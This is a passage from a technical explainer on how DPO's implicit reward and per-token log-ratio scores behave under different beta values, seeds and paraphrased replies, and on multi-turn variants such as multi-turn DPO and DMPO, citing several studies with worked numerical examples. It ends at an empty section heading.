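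Liu and colleagues tuned two models with β between 0.1 and 0.005 and averaged the log ratio for each token in the vocabulary over validation replies. For the Mistral model, more tokens had very large differences when β was smaller. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end marker's log ratio fell most, and it fell further as β decreased. The models also tended to write longer replies. A low score for the end marker may therefore reflect a general preference for length and have little to do with whether a particular reply ended in the right place.

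These log ratios don't include the multiplier β. The theory predicts that they will be larger at a smaller β even if the reward is unchanged, so they can't show whether the token scores changed. The reply scores were about equally accurate across the values of β. They ranked between 71.8 and 76.6 percent of validation pairs correctly for the Mistral model and between 75.0 and 77.8 percent for a Tülu 2 model. Scores from the Tülu 2 model with the smallest β still ranked 75.0 percent of pairs correctly, even though the model's own writing had degenerated.

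*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) varied β over a smaller range with a Mistral 7B model and 3,000 preference pairs. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 increased the model's first-token margin, a measure of confidence, from 3.79 to 4.07. Liu and colleagues found a change in the same direction, although a margin is not a token score.

### Rankings within one training run

A model's scores also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* reports two measurements of change during training, but only one concerns token scores. That measurement, the slow settling mentioned earlier, comes from an ordinary DPO run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 examples with β at 0.1. The researchers scored 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. The top-ranked fifth of tokens early in training overlapped with the top-ranked fifth late in training by 56 percent, compared with 20 percent for two random selections of that size,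 so the early scores already reflect much of the final ranking.

The other measurement concerns learned credit, the weight that a small added network gives each token in the Se-DPO loss. The network bases this weight on the size of the token score and the reference model's uncertainty. In a separate run, the fifth of tokens with the most credit early in training overlapped by only 33.6 percent with the top fifth at the end, and the correlation with the final credit rose from 0.493 to 1.0. These figures describe learned credit and shouldn't be quoted as the stability of DPO's token scores.

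The rising correlations are weaker evidence of convergence than they appear. Later checkpoints are more similar to the last one, whose correlation with itself is 1 by definition, and a quantity that drifted at random would show the same pattern. *Se-DPO* suggests that the high scores on punctuation and line breaks in earlier work reflect an early stage of training. Supporting this would require showing that those particular scores shrink as training continues.

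They also found that, over the second half of training, scores fluctuated most at positions where the reference model spread its probability over many tokens. A wide spread is therefore a practical warning that a score may be unstable. The rank correlation between this spread, measured as entropy, and the variance of the score was 0.86, though the relationship was weaker for tokens with large scores. Fluctuations at neighbouring positions were almost uncorrelated, so adding up the scores over a phrase should average out some of the noise.

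### Comparing separate runs

Two runs with the same data, loss and β can produce different models because the random seed affects, for example, the order of the training examples. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO with five different seeds improved a Qwen3-4B model by similar amounts on a task of explaining the model's internal activations. One score rose by an average of 0.089 (standard deviation 0.010 across seeds) and another by 0.070 (standard deviation 0.009). But models that do equally well on a task can still differ in which words they favour.

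The literature seems to lack a comparison of token scores across seeds, but it would be simple to run. It would involve tuning the same SFT model several times, scoring a fixed set of replies with each version, and measuring how closely the rankings agree. The difference between two versions' log ratios for a token is the log ratio between the two tuned models, because the reference probability cancels. In *Se-DPO*, one ordinary DPO run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model took 97 minutes, so repeating it a handful of times is practical. If a word scores 0.05 in one run and the runs typically differ by 0.05 on such words, its colour is weak evidence of the preferences in the data.

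## Do the scores follow what people preferred or the surface wording?

A token score can explain what people preferred only if the reward behind it follows their preferences, including on text outside the training data. Researchers test this by measuring accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. On new replies, DPO's implicit reward is usually more accurate than guessing, which would give 50 percent. But it depends more on the exact words of a reply than an explicit reward model does, so a good reply may no longer score higher than a worse one after someone rewords it.

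### The first comparisons with explicit reward models

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Their first results suggested that the tuned models did about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning, but they called for fuller study.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, compared implicit and explicit rewards. In each experiment, they trained both on one preference dataset and tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They repeated this with three training sets, three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The two rewards nearly tied on the held-out pairs, where the explicit reward was more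 accurate in 52 percent of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 percent. They reported that the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data dropped by 3 percent on average and by 7 percent at most.

Lin and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they changed only the prompts, training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. In the other, they changed only the replies, keeping the prompts of one dataset but having Llama 3 models write new replies. The explicit reward was more accurate both times, and it was also more useful for choosing new training pairs. After two more rounds of DPO, a small Gemma model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one. All these tests concerned chat, instructions or summaries. Lin and colleagues left code and reasoning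 for later work, and the implicit reward has since done better there.

### The same model and data with two kinds of reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the difference by making the two kinds of reward as similar as possible. They trained both from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes for the prompt and complete reply. The implicit reward is the reply score.

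The researchers trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset whose preferences come from an AI judge. They trained each model with three random seeds. They tested on 200 new pairs from UltraFeedback, and then on the same 200 pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased both replies or translated them into French or Spanish. Three further test sets covered mathematics and code. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

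| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same pairs, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

Averaged over the paraphrases and translations, the explicit reward scores 66.5 percent and the implicit reward 60.2 percent. In the new domains, the implicit reward scores higher, at 72.0 percent compared with 62.1. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward relies more on superficial cues in the wording. They regard even the new UltraFeedback pairs as mildly reworded, since these pairs resemble the training pairs in content but use different words.

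The chat results alone only weakly support this conclusion. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by about 6.5 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. But the implicit reward started much closer to random guessing, so paraphrasing removed nearly half of its lead over guessing, compared with a quarter of the explicit reward's lead.

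Lin and colleagues found a tie on held-out pairs, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points. The amount of data may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues used 2,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs and went through them five times. A reward that depends on particular words should lose more accuracy when it has seen fewer wordings.

A second set of runs gives clearer evidence. The models learned from 1,000 pairs in RewardMATH, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and both rewards then ranked about 97 percent of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, the explicit reward ranked 98.8 percent correctly and the implicit reward 51.5 percent. That is lower than the 73.7 percent the implicit reward reached on the same pairs after training on chat. One possible reason is that correct and incorrect solutions in RewardMATH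 differ in some feature of their wording that doesn't distinguish them in RewardBench.

### Why a synonym doesn't share the credit

Razin and colleagues also worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other reply. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed and that only the last layer learns. For the explicit reward, the change is

$$
\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g \,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle
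$$

Here h is the hidden representation of a prompt with its reply, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets measure how closely two representations align. The other reply's score rises if its representation is closer to the preferred reply's than to the rejected reply's. Since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, the score of a paraphrase of the preferred reply should rise too.

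The formula for the implicit reward is longer, but it becomes simple when every reply is a single token. For a token v after the prompt x̄, it reduces to

$$
\Delta r(\bar x, v) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \langle h_{\bar x}, h_x\rangle \Big( \mathbb{1}[v = y_w] - \mathbb{1}[v = y_l] + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid \bar x) - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid \bar x) \Big)
$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula depends on the token v only through whether v is exactly the preferred token or the rejected one. All other tokens change by the same amount, whatever they mean.

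Suppose people prefer "yes" to "no" as the answer to a question, and training raises the logit of "yes" by 1, lowers the logit of "no" by 1, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The probabilities are invented, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reference model | Tuned model | Log ratio | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.300 | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.072 |
| no | 0.300 | 0.083 | −1.282 | −0.128 |
| certainly | 0.100 | 0.075 | −0.282 | −0.028 |
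| nope | 0.100 | 0.075 | −0.282 | −0.028 |
| All others together | 0.200 | 0.151 | −0.282 | −0.028 |

"Certainly" means much the same as "yes", but its score falls below zero, to the same value as the score for "nope". Both words lose probability only because "yes" gained more than "no" lost. Under the same assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward correctly ranks exactly half of all pairs in which neither token occurred in the training replies. The explicit reward can still rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

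In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Learning*, Im, Danieli and colleagues report that penalizing changes in the combined probability of the two replies improved reward modelling across datasets. In this example, a strong penalty would keep the combined probability of "yes" and "no" at 0.60, so "certainly" and "nope" would still tie, both scoring zero.

In longer replies, the formula compares every token of the new reply with every token of the training replies. Where the preceding texts are similar, a token that also occurs in the preferred reply raises the new reply's reward. A different token can lower it, especially if each of the two tokens would be likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

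### A paraphrase that reverses the ranking

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement. In training, the preferred replies expressed agreement in one of four wordings, such as "A truthful reply is yes". The rejected replies expressed disagreement, for example with "My judgement: no". They trained four small models on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others. With the original wordings, both kinds of reward ranked every pair correctly.

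They then replaced the replies with others of similar meaning, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward again ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2 percent correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so something in the wording must have consistently made the implicit reward score the wrong reply higher.

The word "My" may partly explain this result. It opened two of the four rejected wordings in training, but in the test it opened the preferred replies. If training made "My" less probable as an opening word, the reply that agrees would score lower from its first word, before "certainly". This explanation would still support the researchers' view, since a shared first word would have affected the score more than the reply's meaning did. But the experiment is an extreme case, with very short replies and only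 a few fixed wordings, and the losses on the paraphrased chat replies were far smaller.

### Judging a reply without being able to write it

Another explanation for the lower accuracy is that a DPO model both serves as the reward and writes replies. For many tasks, it is harder to write a correct answer than to recognise one. If the implicit reward could improve only as fast as the model's writing, it would fall behind a model that only judges.

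Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check, but no fast general method is known for finding one. They trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a correct route as the preferred reply and an incorrect one as the rejected reply. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of the pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0 percent. The DPO-trained model also wrote one route for each training and test network, and none was correct.

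The log ratio measures a change in probability, so it can rank a correct route above incorrect ones even if the model will almost never write it. For example, a correct route that becomes three times as probable scores above incorrect routes whose probabilities hardly changed. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can put every correct reply above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct replies grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). A model's difficulty in writing correct answers therefore can't by itself explain poor ranking.

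The implicit reward also differs from the explicit one in two smaller ways. It uses the hidden representations at every position in the reply instead of only the last, and it divides by the reference model's probability. Averaging over all positions in the explicit model didn't remove its advantage on reworded chat. Leaving the reference model out of the implicit reward didn't change the pattern either, so the sensitivity to wording doesn't come from that division.

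### What a highlighted word can mean

These experiments measured the scores of whole replies, but the effect that the single-token formula describes can occur at any position in a reply. A strongly coloured word may have its score because that exact string appeared in preferred replies, and other ways of saying the same thing may not have gained anything.

In the kidney-bean reply, "toxins" has the highest score. Preference training may have promoted warnings about danger, or it may have raised only the word "toxins" and left "poisonous compounds" unchanged or even made it less likely. The coloured reply looks the same in both cases, so one has to score a reworded version to tell them apart.

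Two synonyms can correctly have different scores, because a token's score also depends on the reference model and on what the word leads to. Comparing the total scores of complete replies is a better test. If people like two replies to the same prompt equally well, their totals must be equal under the theory, so a large difference is evidence that the score follows the wording. This matters most for the common assistant phrases that training promotes, because many of them have close equivalents that an assistant seldom uses.

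### Replies that suit different requests

Following preferences also means taking account of what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four replies in different styles, then wrote a prompt for each reply that makes that reply the best choice. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a terse, formal definition suits a user preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone planning a workshop for teenagers.

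Zhou and Li's main measure is pairwise accuracy. For each prompt, they compare the matching reply with each of the other three and count how often the matching reply scores higher. A stricter measure counts how often the matching reply scores higher than all three. The table gives both measures in percent for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last row shows what the results would be if the score ignored the prompt and depended only on the reply.

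| Model | Kind of reward | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Explicit | 67.99 | 46.62 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.68 | 39.26 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.38 | 31.07 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Implicit | 54.48 | 29.91 |
| Score that depends only on the reply | None | 50.00 | 25.00 |

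The figures in the last row follow from the design. The test compares each pair of replies twice, once under a prompt that suits the first reply and once under a prompt that suits the second, so a ranking that ignores the prompt is right exactly half the time. The two DPO models score only about 5 points above this level, which suggests that the prompt has little influence on how their scores rank these replies.

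The Skywork models are the strongest competitors, but the Tülu 3 reward model is a fairer comparison because it has the same underlying model as the Tülu 3 DPO model. The reward model still beats the DPO model's implicit reward by 7.3 points. Part of this lead may come from how Zhou and Li calculated the implicit reward. They added up the log ratios over the reply, whereas the Tülu 3 developers trained with log ratios divided by the reply's length. The tersest replies in the test averaged 528 tokens and the most verbose averaged 1,117, so dividing by length could change many rankings.

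Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of all four replies stayed the same. The Tülu 3 DPO model's ranking stayed the same in 58.8 percent of cases, close to the 60.4 percent for the best explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues reworded the replies instead of the prompts, so the two results don't conflict. Also, a score that depends little on the prompt tends to stay stable when the prompt is reworded.

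### Where the implicit reward holds up

The implicit reward's lead in mathematics and code is harder to explain than its weakness with paraphrases. After training on chat, the explicit reward did little better than guessing on the RewardBench mathematics pairs. The features in its hidden representation that distinguish good chat replies may be of little use for judging a solution. That could explain the explicit reward's low score, but not why the implicit reward reached 73.7 percent, a question Razin and colleagues leave open.

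The scores may partly follow length. When the average token score is negative, as it often is after DPO for text that the tuned model didn't write, longer replies tend to have lower totals. If the incorrect solutions in a test set are usually longer, the implicit reward would rank many pairs correctly even if it didn't measure the quality of the mathematics. Counting how often the shorter solution is correct would show how much of the reward's accuracy length could explain.

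The lead in these domains is compatible with the 2024 results because Lin and colleagues tested neither code nor reasoning. It is also compatible with *RMGAP*, which includes mathematics and code, because a reward can be good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones but poor at matching a style to a request. Zhou and Li checked that all four solutions to each mathematics or code problem were correct, so the solutions differed only in style. On these problems, the Tülu 3 DPO model scored 54.1 percent and the Tülu 3 reward model scored 59.2 percent.

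Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used the implicit reward to build preference data in other languages. They started from a Llama 3 model tuned with DPO on English preferences. For a prompt in Spanish, for example, the model wrote ten Spanish replies. They scored each reply as an answer to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish, and subtracted a penalty for length. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a preference pair for further DPO training.

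After two rounds, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo across English, Spanish, Russian, German and French rose from 13.7 to 26.4 percent. Corrected for length, it rose from 12.3 to 18.2 percent. Results in Swahili, Bengali and Thai also improved in a separate experiment, though Swahili rose only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs in each language to see how often it agreed with the scores. Across the four languages other than English, agreement averaged 65 percent with English prompts and 56 percent with prompts in the same language as the reply. It fell to 47 percent, slightly worse than guessing, when they translated the replies into English before scoring them. They suspect that translation distorts the replies. Sensitivity to wording could also contribute, since a translation contains phrases the model wouldn't have generated.

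An explicit reward model trained on conversations in several languages agreed with GPT-4o on 62 percent of the pairs. Its 3-point deficit could be due to chance, since there were only 400 pairs in these languages, or to its different training data. Razin and colleagues also scored French and Spanish replies to English prompts. Their implicit reward was right for about 61 percent of the pairs, compared with about 65 percent for an explicit reward trained on the same data. Both studies therefore largely support the conclusion that an implicit reward learned from English carries over to other languages, although an explicit one trained on the same pairs can do better.

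An accuracy of 65 percent is useful for training because a model learns from thousands of pairs, so errors that point in different directions partly cancel, though errors that share a direction remain. Without the length penalty, the average reply after one round was 22 percent longer, and the length-corrected win rate was 2.3 points lower. At this accuracy, the implicit reward ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round, and someone who colours the words of a single reply by score can't count on such errors cancelling.

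## What does the theory say about a conversation of many turns?

Computing the log ratio for a whole conversation is no harder than for one reply. We run both models over the transcript and add up the token scores within each assistant turn to get a turn score. Even for a perfectly trained model, the theory doesn't support comparing turn scores to judge whether the assistant got better or worse. For example, a score of 0.70 in turn 2 and 0.10 in turn 9 doesn't show that it got worse. Scores from different turns have no common zero point. The user's replies change the outcome of the conversation but aren't included in any score. And because both models receive the same history, late scores may shrink for reasons unrelated to the quality of the late replies.

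### No common zero

Ordinary DPO can use pairs from the middle of a conversation, but both replies in a pair answer the same history. Here h_k is all the text before the assistant's k-th turn, and y_k is the reply. With h_k as the prompt, the turn score is the reward of y_k minus V(h_k), so scores from different turns are no more comparable than scores of replies to different prompts.

The best possible reply in one turn can score lower than the best possible reply in another, even if its reward is larger. Suppose β is 1. In turn 2, a good reply gets a reward of 1, any other reply gets 0, and the reference model writes a good one 20 percent of the time. V is then log(0.2 × e¹ + 0.8) = 0.30, so a good reply scores 0.70. In turn 9, a good reply gets a reward of 3, any other reply gets 0, and the reference model writes a good one 90 percent of the time. V is then 2.90, so a good reply scores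 0.10.

No amount of such data could show which of the two replies was better, because the data contain no comparison between a reply in turn 2 and a reply in turn 9. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs has this problem too. The training data don't determine the difference between its outputs at different turns, even though those outputs look comparable.

Scores can be compared between replies to the same history, so a low score in turn 9 is a reason to sample other replies at that point and score them. In the example, every other reply would score −2.90, so 0.10 was the best score available.

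### The user's replies

The derivation for single tokens requires the chosen token to determine the next state, which is no longer true once a user replies. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues name multi-turn conversation as a direction for future work. They also suggest that an agent, such as one that browses the web, could learn the best way to explore through DPO on complete records of its actions. Whether the theory supports these uses depends on how predictably the user or website responds.

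Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when something outside the model replies between its turns. They treat each assistant turn as one action and assume that the reward R comes at the end of the conversation. V(h_k) now stands for the prospects of the whole remaining conversation. A turn before the last one can only be worth the average value of the histories it may lead to, so its score S_k is

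$$
S_k = \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{k+1})\big] - V(h_k)
$$

where the average runs over the replies the user might give. The last turn scores R − V(h_n). Adding up all n turns gives

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n} S_k \;=\; R - V(h_1) + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_{k+1})\big] - V(h_{k+1})\Big)
$$

Without the last sum, this would be the result for a single reply, which is the reward minus the value at the start. The last sum has one term for each user reply, equal to the expected value minus the actual value, so a term is negative when the user's reply was more useful than expected.

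Suppose an assistant can ask a clarifying question or answer directly. The reference model does each half of the time, β is 1, and the direct answer is worth 0. If the assistant asks the question, the user is equally likely to give a helpful reply, which leads to a value of 2, or an unhelpful one, which leads to 0. The question is worth 1 on average, so the value at the start is log(0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰) = 0.62. The question scores 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and the direct answer scores 0 − 0.62 = −0.62.

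After the helpful reply, the assistant can write a good answer worth 2.5 or a poor one worth 0. If the reference model writes the good one 57 percent of the time, the value before the answer is 2, so the good answer scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.50.

| Conversation | Reward | Turn scores | Sum of scores | Reward minus starting value | User's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, helpful reply, good answer | 2.5 | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.88 | −1.00 |
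| Question, helpful reply, poor answer | 0 | 0.38, −2.00 | −1.62 | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| Question, unhelpful reply, any answer | 0 | 0.38, 0.00 | 0.38 | −0.62 | +1.00 |
| Direct answer | 0 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 0 |

In the successful conversation, the turn scores add up to 0.88, but the reward minus the starting value is 1.88. The difference of 1.00 comes from the user's part of the conversation. The three conversations with no reward have different totals (−1.62, 0.38 and −0.62), so the totals can't rank conversations by how well they turned out. They can still rank conversations in which the user wrote the same thing. For example, the totals for the good and poor answers after the helpful reply differ by exactly 2.5, as do their rewards.

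The individual scores are correct here. Asking was the better choice, and it scores 0.38 whether or not the user cooperated. Because the sum depends on the assistant's choices and not on its luck, it is a sensible way to judge the assistant but a poor measure of whether the conversation succeeded.

The value also treats the user's replies differently from the model's words. It is a plain average over what the user might say, but over the model's own choices it is a logarithm of averaged exponentials, which gives extra weight to good outcomes because the model can steer towards them. Treating the user's reply as text the model could choose would make the question worth log(0.5 × e² + 0.5 × e⁰) = 1.43 instead of 1, and the tuned model would ask it 81 percent of the time instead of 73. These are the numbers for "I'm" in the earlier two-word example, where the model did choose the second word.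 According to Xiong and colleagues, some earlier work treated the output of external tools this way, as if the model had written it.

The user's terms average zero over many conversations, but in a single conversation they can be large, and they accumulate. Xiong and colleagues show that, with a probability of at least 90 percent, their sum is no larger than four times the square root of the sum of their variances. In the example, one user reply has a variance of 1, so nine such replies would give the sum a standard deviation of 3, well above any turn score in the table. The zero average is also less useful for examining a conversation chosen because it went badly, since such conversations will contain more than their share of unhelpful replies.

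All this applies to a model whose training optimised whole conversations. Ordinary DPO treats each reply as a separate problem, so the formula has no term for the user's next message. But a clarifying question then gets credit only for the later benefits that labellers anticipated. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a clarifying question to argue that labellers can't easily anticipate these benefits. A direct answer usually looks better, and a rater can't tell whether asking was wise without seeing the user's answer and how the assistant used it.

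### The shared history

In turn 9, the reference model's context contains eight earlier replies that it didn't generate. If the tuned model generated them, they show its style, and a language model tends to continue in the style of its context. The reference model may therefore predict the tuned model's style well, which would shrink the log-probability ratio between the two models.

Suppose the tuned model often closes a reply with an offer of further help. In turn 1, the reference model gives the opening word of that offer a probability of 0.05 and the tuned model gives it 0.60, a log ratio of 2.48. By turn 6, the history contains five such offers. The reference model now gives the word 0.70 and the tuned model 0.90, so the log ratio is 0.25. The tuned model is more likely to produce the word than in turn 1, but the word's score is about a tenth as large because the earlier offers have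 made it likely under the reference model too.

Within a single reply, the credit a late word loses in this way goes to the earlier words that made it likely. Ordinary DPO treats each reply as a separate problem, so credit doesn't move between turns. If labellers like the offer in turn 6 as well, its reward raises V(h_6). The score for turn 6 subtracts V(h_6), and no earlier turn's score includes the subtracted reward. Adding up the habit's scores over the conversation would therefore underestimate how much the labellers favoured it.

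This account of late scores is an inference, because the literature seems to lack a direct measurement with a preference-tuned model and its own reference model over many turns. The indirect evidence comes mostly from single replies. Lin and colleagues found that a base model's predictions move closer to an assistant's as the assistant's answer gets longer. *Prefix Text as a Yarn* (2024) reports something similar for text generation across languages. Given the instruction plus a first token, a pretrained model and its SFT version largely agreed on the next token.

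Two further studies measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), the branching factor fell for both base models and assistants as their own text accumulated in the context, and training an assistant made the early decline steeper. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the context with unrelated random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small assistant supplied single words to a 70-billion-parameter base model wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and a few were enough to lower the base model's branching factor to the range typical of assistants.

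A low branching factor shows that a model is confident, but two models can be confident about different words. The log ratio shrinks only if the reference model becomes confident about the words the tuned model uses. The studies also compare base models with assistants, so the difference has more room to shrink than it would between an SFT model and its preference-tuned version.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) made the closest measurement over several turns. They gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller model the same conversation and computed the smaller model's KL divergence from GPT-4.1 at every turn. This is the right kind of quantity because a model's average log ratio on its own text is its KL divergence from the reference. The smaller models, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2-7B, played customers in simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations. Their divergence stayed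 within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns and in some cases fell slightly.

The divergence did not clearly fall, as it should have if a shared history always pulled two models together. But the other models were not tuned from GPT-4.1, which also had the customer's original goal in its input, and this may have kept it from following their habits. The smaller models may also have lost track of the task as GPT-4.1 adapted to their style, so that the two effects offset each other. Dongre and colleagues were studying how well models stay on task, and their results don't establish how large the shared-history effect is.

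### Multi-turn DPO: adding up the assistant's turns

Several training methods replace the single reply with the whole conversation. The simplest is the multi-turn DPO of Xiong and colleagues, who wanted to train models that solve mathematical problems with the help of a Python interpreter. Each turn contains some reasoning and some code, and the interpreter's output comes back before the next turn. The training pairs are whole solutions to the same problem. The loss keeps the form of the DPO loss but uses the sum of the turn log ratios over each solution:

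$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k^w \mid h_k^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^w \mid h_k^w)} - \beta \sum_{k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k^l \mid h_k^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^l \mid h_k^l)}\right)
$$

The superscripts w and l mark the preferred and the rejected solution. (The published formula has them the other way round, which would train the model in the wrong direction and is presumably a slip.)

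The loss masks the interpreter's text, so its tokens stay in the history but add nothing to the sums. The user's words are treated the same way when scoring a chat. Given the history, the probability that the user writes a particular message doesn't depend on which assistant is being scored, so it cancels from the ratio. The two models may assign different probabilities to the user's words, but that difference measures only which model predicts users better.

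Multi-turn DPO partly solves the problem that scores have no common zero. When the turn scores of a solution are added up, the values between turns cancel. Two solutions to the same problem also start from the same value, so their totals are comparable. The score for a single turn is still measured from the value at the point in the solution where that turn begins.

The problem of outside replies disappears only because the interpreter always produces the same output for the same code in the same state, so the actual value always equals the expected value. Xiong and colleagues say that when the replies come from a person or another language model, the loss is biased and can't lead to the best model.

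The clarifying question shows how the bias arises. If the user's reply was unhelpful, the question and the direct answer both earned 0, so labellers should be indifferent. But the best model's totals are 0.38 for the question and −0.62 for the direct answer, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73 percent preference for the question. Training on such pairs would lower the probability of asking until the question and the direct answer were equally likely. Training on pairs in which the user was helpful would raise it. The final model therefore depends on how cooperative the users in the data were and how often each kind of conversation appears in a pair.

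Xiong and colleagues outline a correction that trains a network to estimate values, then uses it to estimate the user's terms and adds them to the loss as a margin. They left this for future work and note that it removes much of the difference between DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning.

The training also ran in rounds, and in one version the model from the previous round became the new reference. The final model's ratio to its latest reference then reflects only the changes from the last round. Its ratio to the original SFT model reflects the changes from all rounds, but no single round used that ratio as the implicit reward.

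### DMPO: one constant for every turn

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, went after the missing zero directly. Their method, DMPO, changes the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the reference model. The usual penalty compares the two models' choices at each point. DMPO compares their occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure d(h, y) is the share of all turns in which a model reaches the history h and then writes y, with later turns discounted by a factor γ per turn. The best solution then has the form

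$$
r(h, y) = \beta \log \frac{d^{*}(h, y)}{d_{\text{ref}}(h, y)} + \beta \log Z
$$

An occupancy measure is a single distribution over all histories and replies, so it needs only one constant Z, whereas the usual penalty needs a different constant for each history. In theory, rewards from different turns are therefore measured from the same zero point.

The probability of reaching a history and writing a reply is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses up to that point. The environment's part is the same for both models, so it cancels in their ratio. This leaves the product of the policy ratios for this turn and all earlier ones, so DMPO's reward for turn 9 is the sum of the turn scores from turn 1 to turn 9. The score of turn 9 alone is the difference between the rewards of turns 9 and 8. Under this theory, a turn with a score of zero has the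 same reward as the turn before it.

Two conversations of different lengths contain Z a different number of times, so it wouldn't cancel from the comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each total by a factor that depends on the number of turns. In the final loss, the log ratio at step t of a conversation with T turns, counted from zero, has the weight

$$
\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1 - \gamma^{\,T-t})}{1 - \gamma^{T}}
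$$

With ten turns and γ at 0.9, the first turn has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.47 and the tenth 0.06. Even with almost no discounting, the weights fall steadily from 1 to 0.1, because an early log ratio is part of every later reward. With γ near zero, only the first turn counts, and DMPO becomes ordinary DPO on that turn.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the solution formula may require an occupancy measure that no model can have. Suppose every conversation has two assistant turns, with nothing to choose in either. The first turn earns 0, the second earns 2, β is 1 and there is no discounting. The formula makes the second turn 7.4 times as frequent as the first, yet every conversation contains exactly one of each. They describe the loss as a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn settings in general.

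The user's replies cause the same problem. Their probabilities cancel from the ratio, so DMPO can be used without knowing them. But a tuned model can't make helpful replies to a question it asks more frequent relative to unhelpful ones, even if the formula for the best occupancy measure requires it. DMPO's approximation therefore hides the effect of chance in the user's replies instead of removing it.

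In tests on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, DMPO beat a DPO loss in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These simulations are a weak test of how well a method handles unpredictable users.

### Starting both conversations at the same turn

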